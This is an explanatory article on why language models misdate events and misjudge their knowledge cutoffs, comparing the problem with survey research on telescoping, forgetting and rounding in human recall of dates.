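# Why language models misdate events and misjudge their own knowledge cutoff

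## What it means for a language model to know a date

A language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a piece of text. It writes by picking a probable word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people often ask them for dates, sometimes directly ("when did this law take effect?") and sometimes without realizing it ("is this still the newest version?"). A model may put an event in the wrong year, give an exact day without any basis, name the wrong month as the end of its training data, or treat a year long past as the current one.

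### Where the dates come from

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Each time the text contains a sentence like "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of stored numbers, to make "1989" slightly more probable after similar words. Many sentences about the Berlin Wall mention that year, so "1989" becomes a near-certain continuation without anyone entering the date in a table of events.

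Language models are less accurate on rarely mentioned dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. They prove that, after pretraining, the share of false answers about such facts should be at least the share that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur only once, we should expect false answers on at least a fifth of all the birthdays. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

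The second stage is post-training, in which developers train the pretrained model on instructions, examples and feedback until it behaves like an assistant. This stage could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers who tune a model for such scores should expect it to give a specific date, such as "September 30", when a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn", would have been true.

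A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the model has no clock. Given the same input, it computes the same probabilities in 2025 and in 2028. Information about the present has to arrive as text, usually in the system prompt, which the developer or operator places before the conversation. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, says on its *System prompts* page that Claude's website and mobile apps use this prompt to supply the current date at the start of every conversation. It also says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other people's software sends text to the model, so programmers who use the API cannot count on them for the date. The prompt published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a slot near the end for the current date and time.

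A language model gets every date in its answers from patterns learned in training, from the prompt, or from arithmetic on the two. Web search results count as part of the prompt, since they also reach the model as text. It can be hard to tell from an answer alone whether a date came from training or the prompt. In August 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a notice from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of two other Claude models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic wrote that these events came after the training-data cutoff, so Claude knows of them "only from this notice". If Opus 5 dates the suspension correctly, its answer is therefore not evidence of what it learned in training.

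### Three questions about time

The simplest question about a date is when an event happened. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers included the years 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year is 2001.

A model can also be wrong about where its own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating the end of models' knowledge, compares the cutoffs developers state with the models' own answers. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, while Anthropic's stated cutoff for it is August 2023.

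A model can also be wrong about today's date. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4o model says it's October 2023?*, a user complained that GPT-4o gave October 2023 as the present. OpenAI's documentation lists that same month as GPT-4o's cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the thread also contains reports of 2021 and March 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the date a model gives as the present comes from its training. The study put ten differently worded requests for the current year to OLMo 2, a model with public training data. The base model gave different years for different wordings. After the first step of post-training, all ten wordings produced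 2023, the most frequent year in the post-training data.

A wrong answer to one of these questions can lead to wrong answers to the others. Suppose a model's training data end in 2024, and in December 2026 a user asks who won the Nobel Peace Prize five years ago. The correct answer is Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov, who won in 2021. A model that mistakes its cutoff for the current date subtracts five from 2024 and names Abiy Ahmed, the 2019 laureate, even though it knows the date of every prize.

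The same mistake appears in a transcript from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). The researchers planted a false founding year for Apple, 1995, and asked for the company's age. The model wrote "If today is 2023" in its reasoning and answered 28. With the true founding year, 1976, the same assumption would give 47, but the correct answer in 2026 is 50.

A wrong cutoff in the system message can also suppress good answers. In another forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone writing on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company appends a sentence with the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message, and said the model otherwise makes more errors about events of the last year. But in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 cited its system prompt for a cutoff of June 2024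 and would not confirm later facts, while another user in the thread could get news up to June 2025 without web search.

### Five cutoffs

People use "knowledge cutoff" for at least five different quantities, and much of the confusion about what models know comes from mistaking one for another.

The *reported cutoff* is the date at which a model's developer says its training data end. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates: training data through July 2025, but knowledge "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that both dates are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Paleka and colleagues call cutoffs more of a guideline than a guarantee. They add that the meaning varies between developers, and that the date may cover only pretraining, in which case later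 user feedback can leak newer facts into the model.

Claude Opus 5 shows how loose the guideline can be. Anthropic's notice in the model's system prompt places June 2026 after the training-data cutoff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists datasets with varying cutoff dates, some collected up to July 2026. Both statements can be true, because data that a company collects in July may consist of old pages or of people's preferences between two answers, and neither need contain any news.

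The *self-reported cutoff* is the date a model gives when someone asks where its knowledge ends. The date may be a pattern from training, or the model may be repeating its system prompt, as GPT-5.4 apparently did.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*. A model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. To find it, they feed the model monthly versions of the same articles and measure perplexity, which is lower for text that the model predicts better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when its version of the tax code dates from 2022. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a plain-language account by Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, attributes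 such gaps partly to the many outdated pages that recent web crawls still pick up.

The remaining two come from asking a model about dated facts. The *measured knowledge boundary* is the date after which its accuracy on such facts falls towards chance. The *claim boundary* is the date after which it mostly stops claiming to know them. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured both with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model only picks a value from a short list; in another, it also has to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". The knowledge boundary is the last quarter in which the model's two-quarter average accuracy stays above a threshold halfway between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020. If a model scored 0.77 on the 2015–2020 facts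 and chance was 0.27, the threshold would be 0.52. For the claim boundary, the threshold is half the rate at which the model claimed to know the 2015–2020 facts.

A model's knowledge and its statements about that knowledge need separate names because a model can be right about something it denies knowing. GPT-5 disclaimed any knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51. "Knowing a date" is therefore best taken to mean giving the right answer more reliably than guessing or simple extrapolation would. The model's statements about its own knowledge are measured separately.

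Here are all five on one timeline, for an invented model that its developer releases in January 2026.

| Date | Cutoff | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Self-reported cutoff | Ask the model where its knowledge ends |
| March 2024 | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Find the monthly version with the lowest perplexity |
| December 2024 | Measured knowledge boundary for election results | Ask about dated elections and see when accuracy drops towards chance |
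| June 2025 | Claim boundary for election results | Ask about the same elections and see when the model mostly stops claiming to know |
| September 2025 | Reported cutoff | Read the developer's documentation |

If a user asks this model about an election in March 2025, it will probably give a confident answer that is little better than a guess. Its answer about an election in June 2024 is probably right, but a user who trusted the model's self-reported cutoff would disregard it.

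The order and spacing of these dates vary among real models. For GPT-5, Qian and colleagues found the knowledge boundary, the claim boundary and the reported cutoff all in the third quarter of 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, the knowledge boundary was in mid-2021, the claim boundary was in early 2023, and the reported cutoff is December 2023.

### Measuring how wrong a date is

Dating error is the reported date minus the true date, so a positive error means the model placed the event too recently. The three answers about Kalai's dissertation have errors of +1, +4 and +6 years. All three are positive, but three answers about one dissertation cannot show a general tendency. Survey researchers call it telescoping when dating errors lean in one direction across many events.

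Averages of signed errors can mislead, as five invented events show.

| Event | True year | Model's year | Dating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1998 | 2002 | +4 |
| B | 2004 | 2001 | −3 |
| C | 2009 | 2011 | +2 |
| D | 2015 | 2010 | −5 |
| E | 2018 | 2020 | +2 |

The average signed error is zero because the errors cancel out, even though the model got every year wrong. The average absolute error, which ignores the signs, is (4 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 2) / 5 = 3.2 years. Both figures are useful because they call for different remedies. If every error were +3, subtracting three years from each answer would correct them all, but no single shift would correct all five errors above.

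A model can also attach a probability to a date, or give a range instead of a single year. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the dates it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A range stated with a probability is called a prediction interval. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the model had given each of its five years as "plus or minus two, with 80% probability". Only C and E fall inside, so coverage is 40%. With plus or minus four, only D falls outside, so coverage is 80%, which matches the stated probability. Five events are too few to show that the model is miscalibrated, because ranges with a true coverage of 80% would contain two or fewer of the five true years about 6% of the time by chance, if the errors are independent.

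Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which assigns equal probability to all possible texts is perfectly calibrated in their sense, even though it has learned nothing about the language. Similarly, a model could give every day of the year a 1/365 chance of being someone's birthday. A range from 1900 to 2026 covers nearly every event that people ask about but is too wide to be useful, so date ranges have to be judged on both coverage and width.

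A test of a language model needs to separate facts that the model never learned from facts that it puts in the wrong year. Survey researchers have had to make the same distinction since the 1960s, between events that people forget and events that they misdate. When an interviewer asks a household what it spent on repairs in the last three months, the household may forget one job or include another from five months ago. The first mistake lowers the total and the second raises it, so the total can look plausible even when both occur.

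## Survey experiments on how people misdate events

The US Census Bureau faced both mistakes in measuring what American households spent on home repairs and alterations. Between February 1960 and March 1961, it ran a field experiment to measure the two mistakes separately. Neter and Waksberg (1964) published the results in *A Study of Response Errors in Expenditures Data from Household Interviews*. In *Response Effects in Surveys*, a review of research on survey error, Sudman and Bradburn (1974) called the study "probably the best single study of telescoping effects on memory".

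### Home repairs and the bounded interview

The Bureau divided more than 5,000 households into 30 groups, according to *Laboratory-based Research on the Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology*. The groups differed in how far back the questions reached and in whether the interview was bounded. In an unbounded interview, the interviewer asks what the household has spent over a period such as the last month. A bounded interview follows an earlier one with the same household. The interviewer reads out the jobs the household reported last time, asks what it has done since, and checks the new answers against the old list for duplicates. A roof repair reported in January therefore cannot be counted again as a February repair.

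For example, an interviewer might ask a household about the last three months. In the bounded version of the interview, an interviewer had also visited the household exactly three months earlier.

| Job | True time | Household's answer | Unbounded total | Bounded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutter | 1 month ago | 1 month ago | Counted | Counted |
| Window | 2 months ago | 4 months ago | Left out | Counted |
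| Tap | 2 months ago | Forgotten | Left out | Left out |
| Fence | 4 months ago | 1 month ago | Counted | Struck out |
| Boiler | 5 months ago | 2 months ago | Counted | Struck out |

The true total is three jobs. The unbounded total is also three, but only the gutter belongs in it. In the bounded interview, the fence and the boiler are excluded because they are already on the old list, and the window is counted because the household realizes it came after the earlier visit. The bounded total is therefore two. The tap is missing from both totals, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of forgetting. The difference of one job is the net result of misdating, which moved two jobs into the period and one out of it.

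In a real survey, the bounded and unbounded interviews are with different households, so the subtraction works only on averages. It also assumes that both groups are equally willing to report what they remember. People who have been interviewed before may report less the next time, which survey researchers call conditioning. The bounded total would then be too low, and the difference would overstate telescoping. Neter and Waksberg therefore gave two sets of estimates, one of which allows for conditioning. The table shows how much more households reported in unbounded interviews about a single month than in bounded ones. The figures are as reproduced by Sudman and Bradburn.

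| Size of job | Extra jobs | Extra spending | Extra jobs, allowing for conditioning | Extra spending, allowing for conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 30% | 34% | 8% | 4% |
| $20–99 | 62% | 71% | 28% | 33% |
| $100 and over | 56% | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| All jobs | 40% | 55% | 15% | 39% |

For the smallest jobs, conditioning could account for nearly the whole difference. An excess of 4% in spending, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for large jobs is stronger because the two sets of estimates agree, and the 56% excess in the number of jobs is about three times its standard error. People could put a job in the wrong month even when they were sure it had happened.

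When Neter and Waksberg asked about three months instead of one, households reported substantially fewer small jobs but almost the same number of large ones. Sudman and Bradburn used the bounded interviews, where misdating should matter little, to estimate that the chance of reporting a job costing less than $100 fell by about 14% with each passing month. They estimated no forgetting for larger jobs, and suggested that a new kitchen or porch reminds its owners that they paid for it.

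Fading memory was only one reason households left out jobs. Households that had to cover six months reported substantially fewer jobs for the most recent month than households that had to cover only that month. The month was equally recent for both groups, so the longer task itself seems to have led households to leave out some jobs.

Over six months, forgetting and telescoping nearly canceled out in the total number of jobs reported, which differed by only 0.6% between unbounded and bounded recall. But before any allowance for conditioning, respondents in unbounded interviews reported 20% fewer jobs under $10 and 32% more jobs of $100 and over than those with bounded recall.

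Sudman and Bradburn put the two errors into one formula. If *t* is the length of the period in months, the net error in the total is

a × e^(−ft) × (1 + log₁₀(st) / t) − 1

Here *a* is the share of events that people would report if they forgot nothing, *f* sets how fast they forget, and *s* sets how strongly they telescope. For small repairs the estimates are *f* = 0.15 and *s* = 4. With *a* = 1, the formula gives a total that is 38% too high for one month, 8% too high for two months and 13% too low for three. Telescoping outweighs forgetting in short periods, because the same few misplaced events are a larger part of a small total, but not in longer ones. For large repairs the estimates are *f* = 0, meaning no forgetting, and *s* = 3.5, so the total is still 34% too high at three months.

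The formula fits the data fairly well, but the comparison is not a strong test. In unbounded interviews, households reported small repairs at 73% of the one-month rate for a two-month period and 55% for a three-month period, while the formula predicts 78% and 63%. Sudman and Bradburn acknowledge that they had few data points and used some of them both to fit the formula and to check it.

### A week of food in Addis Ababa

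Abate, de Brauw and colleagues (2020), in *Telescoping Causes Overstatement in Recalled Food Consumption*, tested whether bounding also changes reports of eating, which is much more frequent than household repairs. They randomly assigned households in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, to a bounded or an unbounded interview, and analyzed answers from 890 of them. Both groups went through the same list of 128 foods. The unbounded group reported what it had eaten in the last seven days. The bounded group reported what it had eaten since a uniformed survey supervisor visited exactly seven days earlier.

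This visit usually took less than five minutes, and the supervisor did not collect a list of foods, so the interviewer had nothing to strike out, unlike in the Census Bureau's study. The visit could only help people remember when the week began. Even so, the unbounded group reported food worth 16% more per person, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4% to 25.9%. The difference is roughly one day's food, since an extra day would add 14% to a week's total.

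The excess was 40% by value for meat and eggs, but 10% for staple crops. For foods that households ate nearly every day, the two groups' answers were almost the same. According to Abate and colleagues, someone who eats bread daily can multiply a usual amount by seven without recalling any particular meal, so a clearer starting point makes no difference. But someone who eats chicken occasionally has to remember the last time and decide whether it was six days ago or nine.

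Nobody weighed the food, so the lower figure is not necessarily correct. The bounded group may have been tired of visitors and said "no" more often to get through the list. Abate and colleagues argue against this, partly on the grounds that the first visit was short. Impatient people should also have skipped more foods towards the end of the list, but the gap between the groups was no larger for later foods. These checks make misdating the better explanation, though some loss of cooperation remains possible.

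Abate and colleagues also describe two unpublished experiments. In Indonesia, reported food consumption was 24% higher in unbounded interviews than in bounded ones. In the Marshall Islands, an earlier visit made no difference, but this was a weak test of bounding because the visit did not mark the start of the reporting period. Interviewers still asked about "the last 7 days" instead of the time since the visit, and two-thirds of the households had been visited eight or more days earlier.

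Abate and colleagues advise against correcting old surveys by treating seven reported days as eight. The excess differs between foods and was larger in small households than in large ones, so a single correction would fix the average but leave many of the individual totals wrong.

### Hospital stays in Vietnam

In *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure*, Le, Flores and colleagues (2020) compared the hospital stays people reported, and what they said they had paid, with the hospital's records. They recruited 1,397 households from the admissions list of a public hospital in Bavi, a rural district of Hanoi, choosing them so that the known stays were spread evenly over the 15 months before the interview. Interviewers asked about the last six or the last twelve months and were not allowed to mention the stay they already knew about.

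People dated 70% of the stays they reported to the correct month. Forward telescoping was rare for stays up to about eight months before the interview and slightly more common for older ones. Backward telescoping was rare throughout. Forgetting was the larger problem, as households did not report 30% of the matched admissions.

The study made accurate dating easier because interviewers named the months at which the period began and ended, and households could consult patient records or other documents. When a reported stay could correspond to more than one hospital record, Le and colleagues chose the record closest to the reported date. This rule can only make dates look more accurate, though they doubt that it changed much, because most of the differences were small.

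### Why the two studies differ

The Ethiopian and Vietnamese results can be reconciled, because a dating error that is large for a weekly food survey can have little effect on a study of hospital stays. Suppose that people date every event one day too recently. A report on the last seven days then includes eight days of events, an excess of 14%. In a record check by month, only the events from the last day of each month are placed in the wrong month, so about 97% are still correct.

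The events also differ, since a hospital stay disrupts a household and leaves paperwork, unlike a chicken dinner. Rarity alone does not seem to make people date events accurately, because large repairs are rare and still showed strong telescoping in the Census Bureau's experiment. The documents and named months in Vietnam probably helped more. Across the studies that Sudman and Bradburn reviewed, using records lowered the amount people reported by about 10% on average, mainly because dated receipts kept them from including older events. Prompting people with lists or pictures raised reports by about the same amount, since it reminded them of forgotten events without showing when they happened.

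The two designs also measure different things. A record check gives the direction and size of each event's dating error, and separately shows which events people forgot. But it needs good records. In Vietnam, 150 reported stays were missing from the hospital's files, and some may have been at other hospitals. Sudman and Bradburn describe the same problem in comparing reported purchases with a department store chain's records. They had to treat a purchase missing from the records as misdated, although the customer might have named the wrong store.

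Randomized bounding works without records, but it measures only the net effect on a total. It cannot show how far any event was misdated, and events wrongly moved into the period cancel out events wrongly moved out of it. An excess in the total also does not prove that people's dates are biased towards the present. *Telescoping is not time compression* (Rubin and Baddeley, 1989) points out that unbiased dating errors can produce an excess too, provided that the errors grow with the age of the event and that no future events can be misdated into the period.

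Large record checks confirm that people both forget and misdate events. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2023), in *What leads to measurement errors?*, linked three major US surveys to New York State's records of food stamps and cash welfare. In one of the surveys, 59% of the people who had received cash welfare did not report it. People failed to report benefits more often as the time between the benefit and the interview increased. People who had received benefits only before the period the survey asked about also sometimes reported them as falling within it. Stigma kept some people from reporting benefits, so the 59% does not reflect forgetting alone.

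### News events and the reversal at about three years

Household surveys seldom ask about anything more than a year old. Researchers can test memory for older events by using news, because they can look up the true dates. News events are also closer to what people ask language models about. Janssen, Chessa and Murre (2006), in *Memory for time*, found a small backward telescoping effect for recent news and a large forward one for remote news.

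Wikenigma's *Telescoping effect* quotes a passage from their results. People made almost no errors, on average, when dating news from the last 100 days. They placed events from 100 to 1,000 days ago too far back. At around three years the average error was close to zero again, and they placed older events too recently.

The average error is zero at three years because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and pooling news of all ages could hide the reversal in the same way. The age at which the error changes direction is probably not fixed in human memory. According to an article in NZSM Online, forward telescoping starts at about two years, and researchers around the world have replicated the tendency for several types of events.

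The backward shift for fairly recent news seems to contradict the Census Bureau's finding of net forward telescoping within a few months. The results may differ partly because news and home repairs are different kinds of events. The measures also differ, since Janssen and colleagues averaged the errors in people's dates, while the Census Bureau used bounded interviews to detect how many events cross the edge of a period. Rubin and Baddeley's argument implies that more events can cross into the period than out of it even if the average dating error is zero.

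Janssen and colleagues had some participants give calendar dates, such as "July 2004", and others give distances, such as "3 weeks ago", while two further groups could choose either format. Calendar dates were more accurate, but participants who could choose preferred distances for news and for remote events.

### Heaping on round dates

People tend to round when they report how long ago something happened. Survey researchers call it heaping when far more answers fall on one date than the events would justify, and Sawers (2013), in *Measuring and modelling concurrency*, gives "six months ago" as an example. If three repairs took place five, six and seven months ago and respondents date all of them to "six months ago", the dating errors are −1, 0 and +1 month. These average zero, so there is no telescoping, but the sixth month now appears to have had three repairs and the months on either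 side none.

Heaping distorts a survey's total most when the cutoff coincides with a popular round answer. If a survey asks about the last six months, respondents may round repairs from five and seven months ago to "six months ago." The total is too high if the survey's designers count that answer as inside the period, because it then includes the repair from seven months ago, and too low if they count it as outside, because it then omits the repair from five months ago.

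Sawers discusses a measure from HIV research that uses a round date. Researchers ask people in sub-Saharan Africa a standard set of questions about when their recent sexual relationships began and last continued, then calculate how many had overlapping relationships exactly six months before the interview. Anyone who answers "six months ago" for both the end of one relationship and the start of another will seem to have had overlapping relationships, even if they did not.

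The available checks suggest that the effect is small there. In one South African survey, the share of men with overlapping relationships stayed within half a percentage point from two to eight months before the interview, with no spike at six. Sawers also cites an analysis by Brewer and colleagues, which found neither telescoping nor consistent heaping in five studies where both partners dated their sexual contacts. Comparing partners' answers is useful where no records exist, but it is a weaker check than a dated hospital file because it can't detect an error when both partners make the same mistake.

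## Theories of dating error and which can apply to a language model

In 1974, Sudman and Bradburn attributed telescoping to a compressed sense of time. Their formula for recall errors uses a logarithm taken from Weber's law, a rule from the psychology of perception. To explain why the errors ran mostly towards the present, they also proposed that respondents want to do the task well and so report too much when in doubt. They compared this to crop surveys, where workers who were unsure where a plot ended counted the doubtful plants as inside it. The overstatement was larger for smaller plots.

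It is hard to say what a compressed sense of time would be in a language model. Later explanations of dating error require neither that nor an eager respondent, so they are better suited to comparison with language models.

### Errors that grow with age

*Telescoping is not time compression* argues that unbiased errors can inflate a count, which is easiest to see with numbers. Rubin and Baddeley's full model also assumes that people remember recent events better, but a simple example can leave this out.

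Suppose that one event happens every month, and a survey asks people how many happened in the last 12 months. People date half the events as 20% more recent than they were and half as 20% older. They therefore include events dated too recently if they are up to 15 months old (80% of 15 is 12), but events dated too far back only if they are up to 10 months old (120% of 10 is 12). On average, people report 12.5 events instead of 12, an excess of 4.2%, even though their dating errors average out to zero.

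If the errors are a fraction *e* of the event's age in each direction, the excess is e² / (1 − e²), so errors of 50% would give an excess of 33%. The excess depends on errors growing with the event's age. If every error were two months, whatever the event's age, the survey would count 14 months of half the events and 10 months of the other half, an average of exactly 12.

Rubin and Baddeley measured how dating errors grow over time by asking psychologists to date research talks from the previous two years. The errors increased by 0.4 days for every day that had passed, so the error for a talk from 200 days ago was about 40 days larger than for a talk from 100 days ago. They found the same pattern when psychologists dated talks they had given themselves.

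The errors ran towards the middle of the two years, which fits less well with the idea that dates are right on average. People who know the limits of a period will not guess outside it, so any errors they make will place the oldest talks too late and the newest too early.

### Bounding and rounding

Bradburn later gave up the idea of compressed time. In a chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (1994), Bradburn, Huttenlocher and Hedges argue that memory for dates is inexact but unbiased, and that bias enters the reported dates when people turn a vague memory into an answer.

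They give the example of a question about doctor's visits in the last 30 days. If someone's visit was 31 days ago and their memory of the date has a standard deviation of 11 days, they have slightly more than a 46% chance of placing it inside the period. For a visit 29 days ago, with a standard deviation of 9 days, the chance of placing it outside is slightly less than 46%. The difference is under one percentage point, but similar differences add up over the days around the boundary. In another example, the period is four days long and the standard deviation is half the event's age. Counting events up to 50 days old, they get 5.27 reports for every 4 events that belong in the period, an excess of 32%.

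Huttenlocher, Hedges and Prohaska tested the idea in 1988 on 115 students at the University of Chicago, who listed the films they had seen on campus and dated them. The film schedule supplied the true dates. Students tended to date films from the start of the period too late and films from the end too early. Students asked about only the last two months also reported more films for those months than students asked about eight months did. They really had seen the extra films in those two months, so telescoping did not cause the difference.

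Rounding also biases estimates toward the present. People who are unsure how many days ago something happened tend to answer 7, 10, 14, 21, 30 or 60, and the larger values are further apart. Anything from 12 to 17.5 days rounds to 14. If the remembered ages are evenly spread, their average in that range is 14.75 days, so the answer "14 days" is three-quarters of a day too recent on average. Under the same assumption, the answer "30 days" covers everything from 25.5 to 45 days and is on average more than five days too recent.

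Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn looked for this in 1990 by asking 629 people when they had last been interviewed for the General Social Survey, a large US survey. The answers clustered on round values, and the older the interview, the more people underestimated how long ago it was. People also seem to have assumed an upper limit of 60 days, perhaps because they didn't expect to be asked about such a minor event from long ago. All 37 people whose interview was more than 60 days old gave an answer below 60 days.

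### Accessibility

Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982), in *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, propose that people judge an event's age by how much they can remember about it. Memories fade, so an event that someone remembers in detail probably happened recently. This rule of thumb fails for events that were more memorable from the start.

One study tested whether people judge more memorable events to be more recent. It used 19 pairs of similar events from the 1970s and 1980, with one event in each pair more memorable. Fifteen students rated how recent each event was, from 0 to 9. A DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and another crashed in Antarctica that November, but the students rated the better-known Chicago crash as more recent, at 7.1 against 5.5. Across all pairs, the memorable events averaged 5.7 and the others 5.1, although the memorable ones were very slightly older.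 The difference was statistically significant across students and across pairs, but it fell just short of significance in a stricter test that allowed for both kinds of variation at once.

In a second experiment, one group of students wrote down everything they knew about 40 news events from early January 1982, while another group rated how recent the events were. The number of facts recalled about an event correlated with its recency rating at 0.80 in the first week and 0.68 two months later. The true dates correlated with the ratings at only 0.18 and 0.34, respectively. This comparison is biased in the theory's favor, because the events all came from newspapers of a single eight-day period and their true dates varied little.

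Knowing more about an event can also help people date it more accurately. In another chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's volume, Skowronski, Betz and colleagues report that diary keepers showed less telescoping for events they remembered well. The bias nearly disappeared once the researchers removed dates that the diary keepers called pure guesses. Accessibility alone would make well-remembered events seem too recent, so it probably matters most when the remembered details contain no clue to the date.

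A well-known event can even feel further away. *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far* (Zauberman, Diehl and Bhargave, 2010) reports three studies in which an event felt more distant if it had set off many later events. The effect was independent of the date people estimated, so someone may give the right year for an event and still feel that it happened ages ago.

### Reconstruction from anchor points

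People seldom remember a date outright. In a study that Skowronski, Betz and colleagues cite, participants directly recalled the exact date of 9% of the events they had taken part in and 4% of those they had only heard about. For other events, people have to infer the date from clues. Someone who remembers arguing with the instructor of a Monday class can infer that the argument was on a Monday, and someone who remembers snow on the ground can guess that it was winter. *Memory for the time of past events* (Friedman, 1993), a review of the research, concludes that human memory has no single natural code for time and that people keep reconstructing the order of their past.

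In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, the psychologist Storms (2024) tested this on 24 years of a private diary. A computer program showed the entries in random order without their dates, and Storms tried to date each one. Of 2,542 events, Storms dated 57 (2.24%) exactly. The average absolute error was 545 days, about a year and a half. Storms placed 1,289 events too far back and 1,196 too recently, and the average signed error was 27 days towards the past.

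Storms vividly remembered meeting Jimmy Carter in New York but had to work out the date by counting the summer holidays since that trip. Storms reasoned that other events must have happened shortly before the family moved to the countryside. Storms gave up trying to classify these strategies after a few days because the categories seemed arbitrary, so the account of them comes from later reflection. The program also hid capitalized names for Storms to fill in. The average dating error was 298 days when Storms correctly supplied both a person and a place, and 627 days when Storms supplied neither.

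Group experiments also suggest that people need links to other events to date an event. In *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, participants dated stories from a US television program that were hard to connect to anything else happening at the time. They could tell apart the times of stories from the last month or two, but not those of older stories. They dated ordinary news events accurately over the whole period.

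When clues are weak, the best guess also depends on when such events usually happen. Suppose the clues suggest 1990, give or take 10 years, while events of this kind typically date from 2010, give or take 15. Statisticians call the typical date and its spread a prior. If both uncertainties are standard deviations of normal distributions, the best estimate is an average of the two dates, each weighted by one over the square of its uncertainty. The weights are 1/100 for the clues and 1/225 for the prior, or 69% and 31% of the total, so the estimate is about 1996. If the clues suggest 2022 instead, the estimate is about 2018.

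If the clues point to the true years, the older event is dated six years too late and the newer one four years too early. This is still a sensible way to guess, because combining the clues with the prior reduces the uncertainty from 10 years to about 8.3. Better clues reduce the prior's influence. If they were accurate to within 2 years, the prior would get less than 2% of the weight.

Such a pull could explain why people in *Memory for time* dated recent news too far back and older news too recently. But the dates of recent events would also shift back because people can't place them in the future, so this pattern alone doesn't show that people use a prior.

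### Possible counterparts in a language model

The table lists a possible counterpart in a language model for each explanation. These counterparts are hypotheses, and evidence that an explanation holds for people is not evidence that it holds for a model.

| Explanation | Possible counterpart | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that grow with age | Less text about earlier periods | Errors are larger for periods with less text, but average about zero away from the cutoff | Errors are equally large however much text there is, or they lean one way well before the cutoff |
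| Bounding and rounding | The cutoff as an upper limit, and common years as round values | Dates of events just before the cutoff are too early, and wrong answers heap on common years | Errors just before the cutoff run equally in both directions, and wrong answers do not heap |
| Accessibility | How often the text mentions an event | Of two events from the same month, the model gives the more frequently mentioned one a later date | There is no difference, or the opposite one, when the text states both dates equally often |
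| Reconstruction | Links to events with known dates, and common years as a prior | Events with good links get better dates, and other dates move towards common years | Links make no difference, and uncertain dates do not move towards common years |

To test whether dating errors depend more on the amount of text about a period or on its age, researchers need an older period that has more text than a later one. If the amount of text matters more, a model trained on more text about 1944 than about 1954 should date events from 1944 more accurately.

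There is some evidence that models distinguish remote years less sharply. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. Larger models tended to rate neighboring years as more alike the further they were from about 2025, with differences shrinking roughly logarithmically. A model that hardly distinguishes 1740 from 1750 might well misdate events from that decade. But Li and colleagues did not ask the models to date any events, and they set 2025 as the reference year for their main analyses. When they estimated the reference year from the ratings instead, they got 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B.

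The training cutoff limits the dates a model gives to events less strictly than the present limits the dates a person gives. People know that they cannot remember an event from next year, but a model can write any year, and its training text contains plans and forecasts for years after the cutoff. Still, the text carries information about when the present was. van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the year when a model's verbs switch from past tense to present or future after phrases such as "In 2023 there". Across 13 models, the switch year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. This makes an upper limit on event dates plausible, though verb tense and the dating of events could depend on different patterns.

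A model with a much earlier cutoff would allow a stronger test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of historical text with later material filtered out. It also describes a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Researchers could ask this model and a modern one to date events from the few years before the historical model's cutoff. If the cutoff acts as an upper limit, the historical model should tend to date these events too early, and the modern model should not. If both models make the same errors, something else is responsible, such as confusion between similar events.

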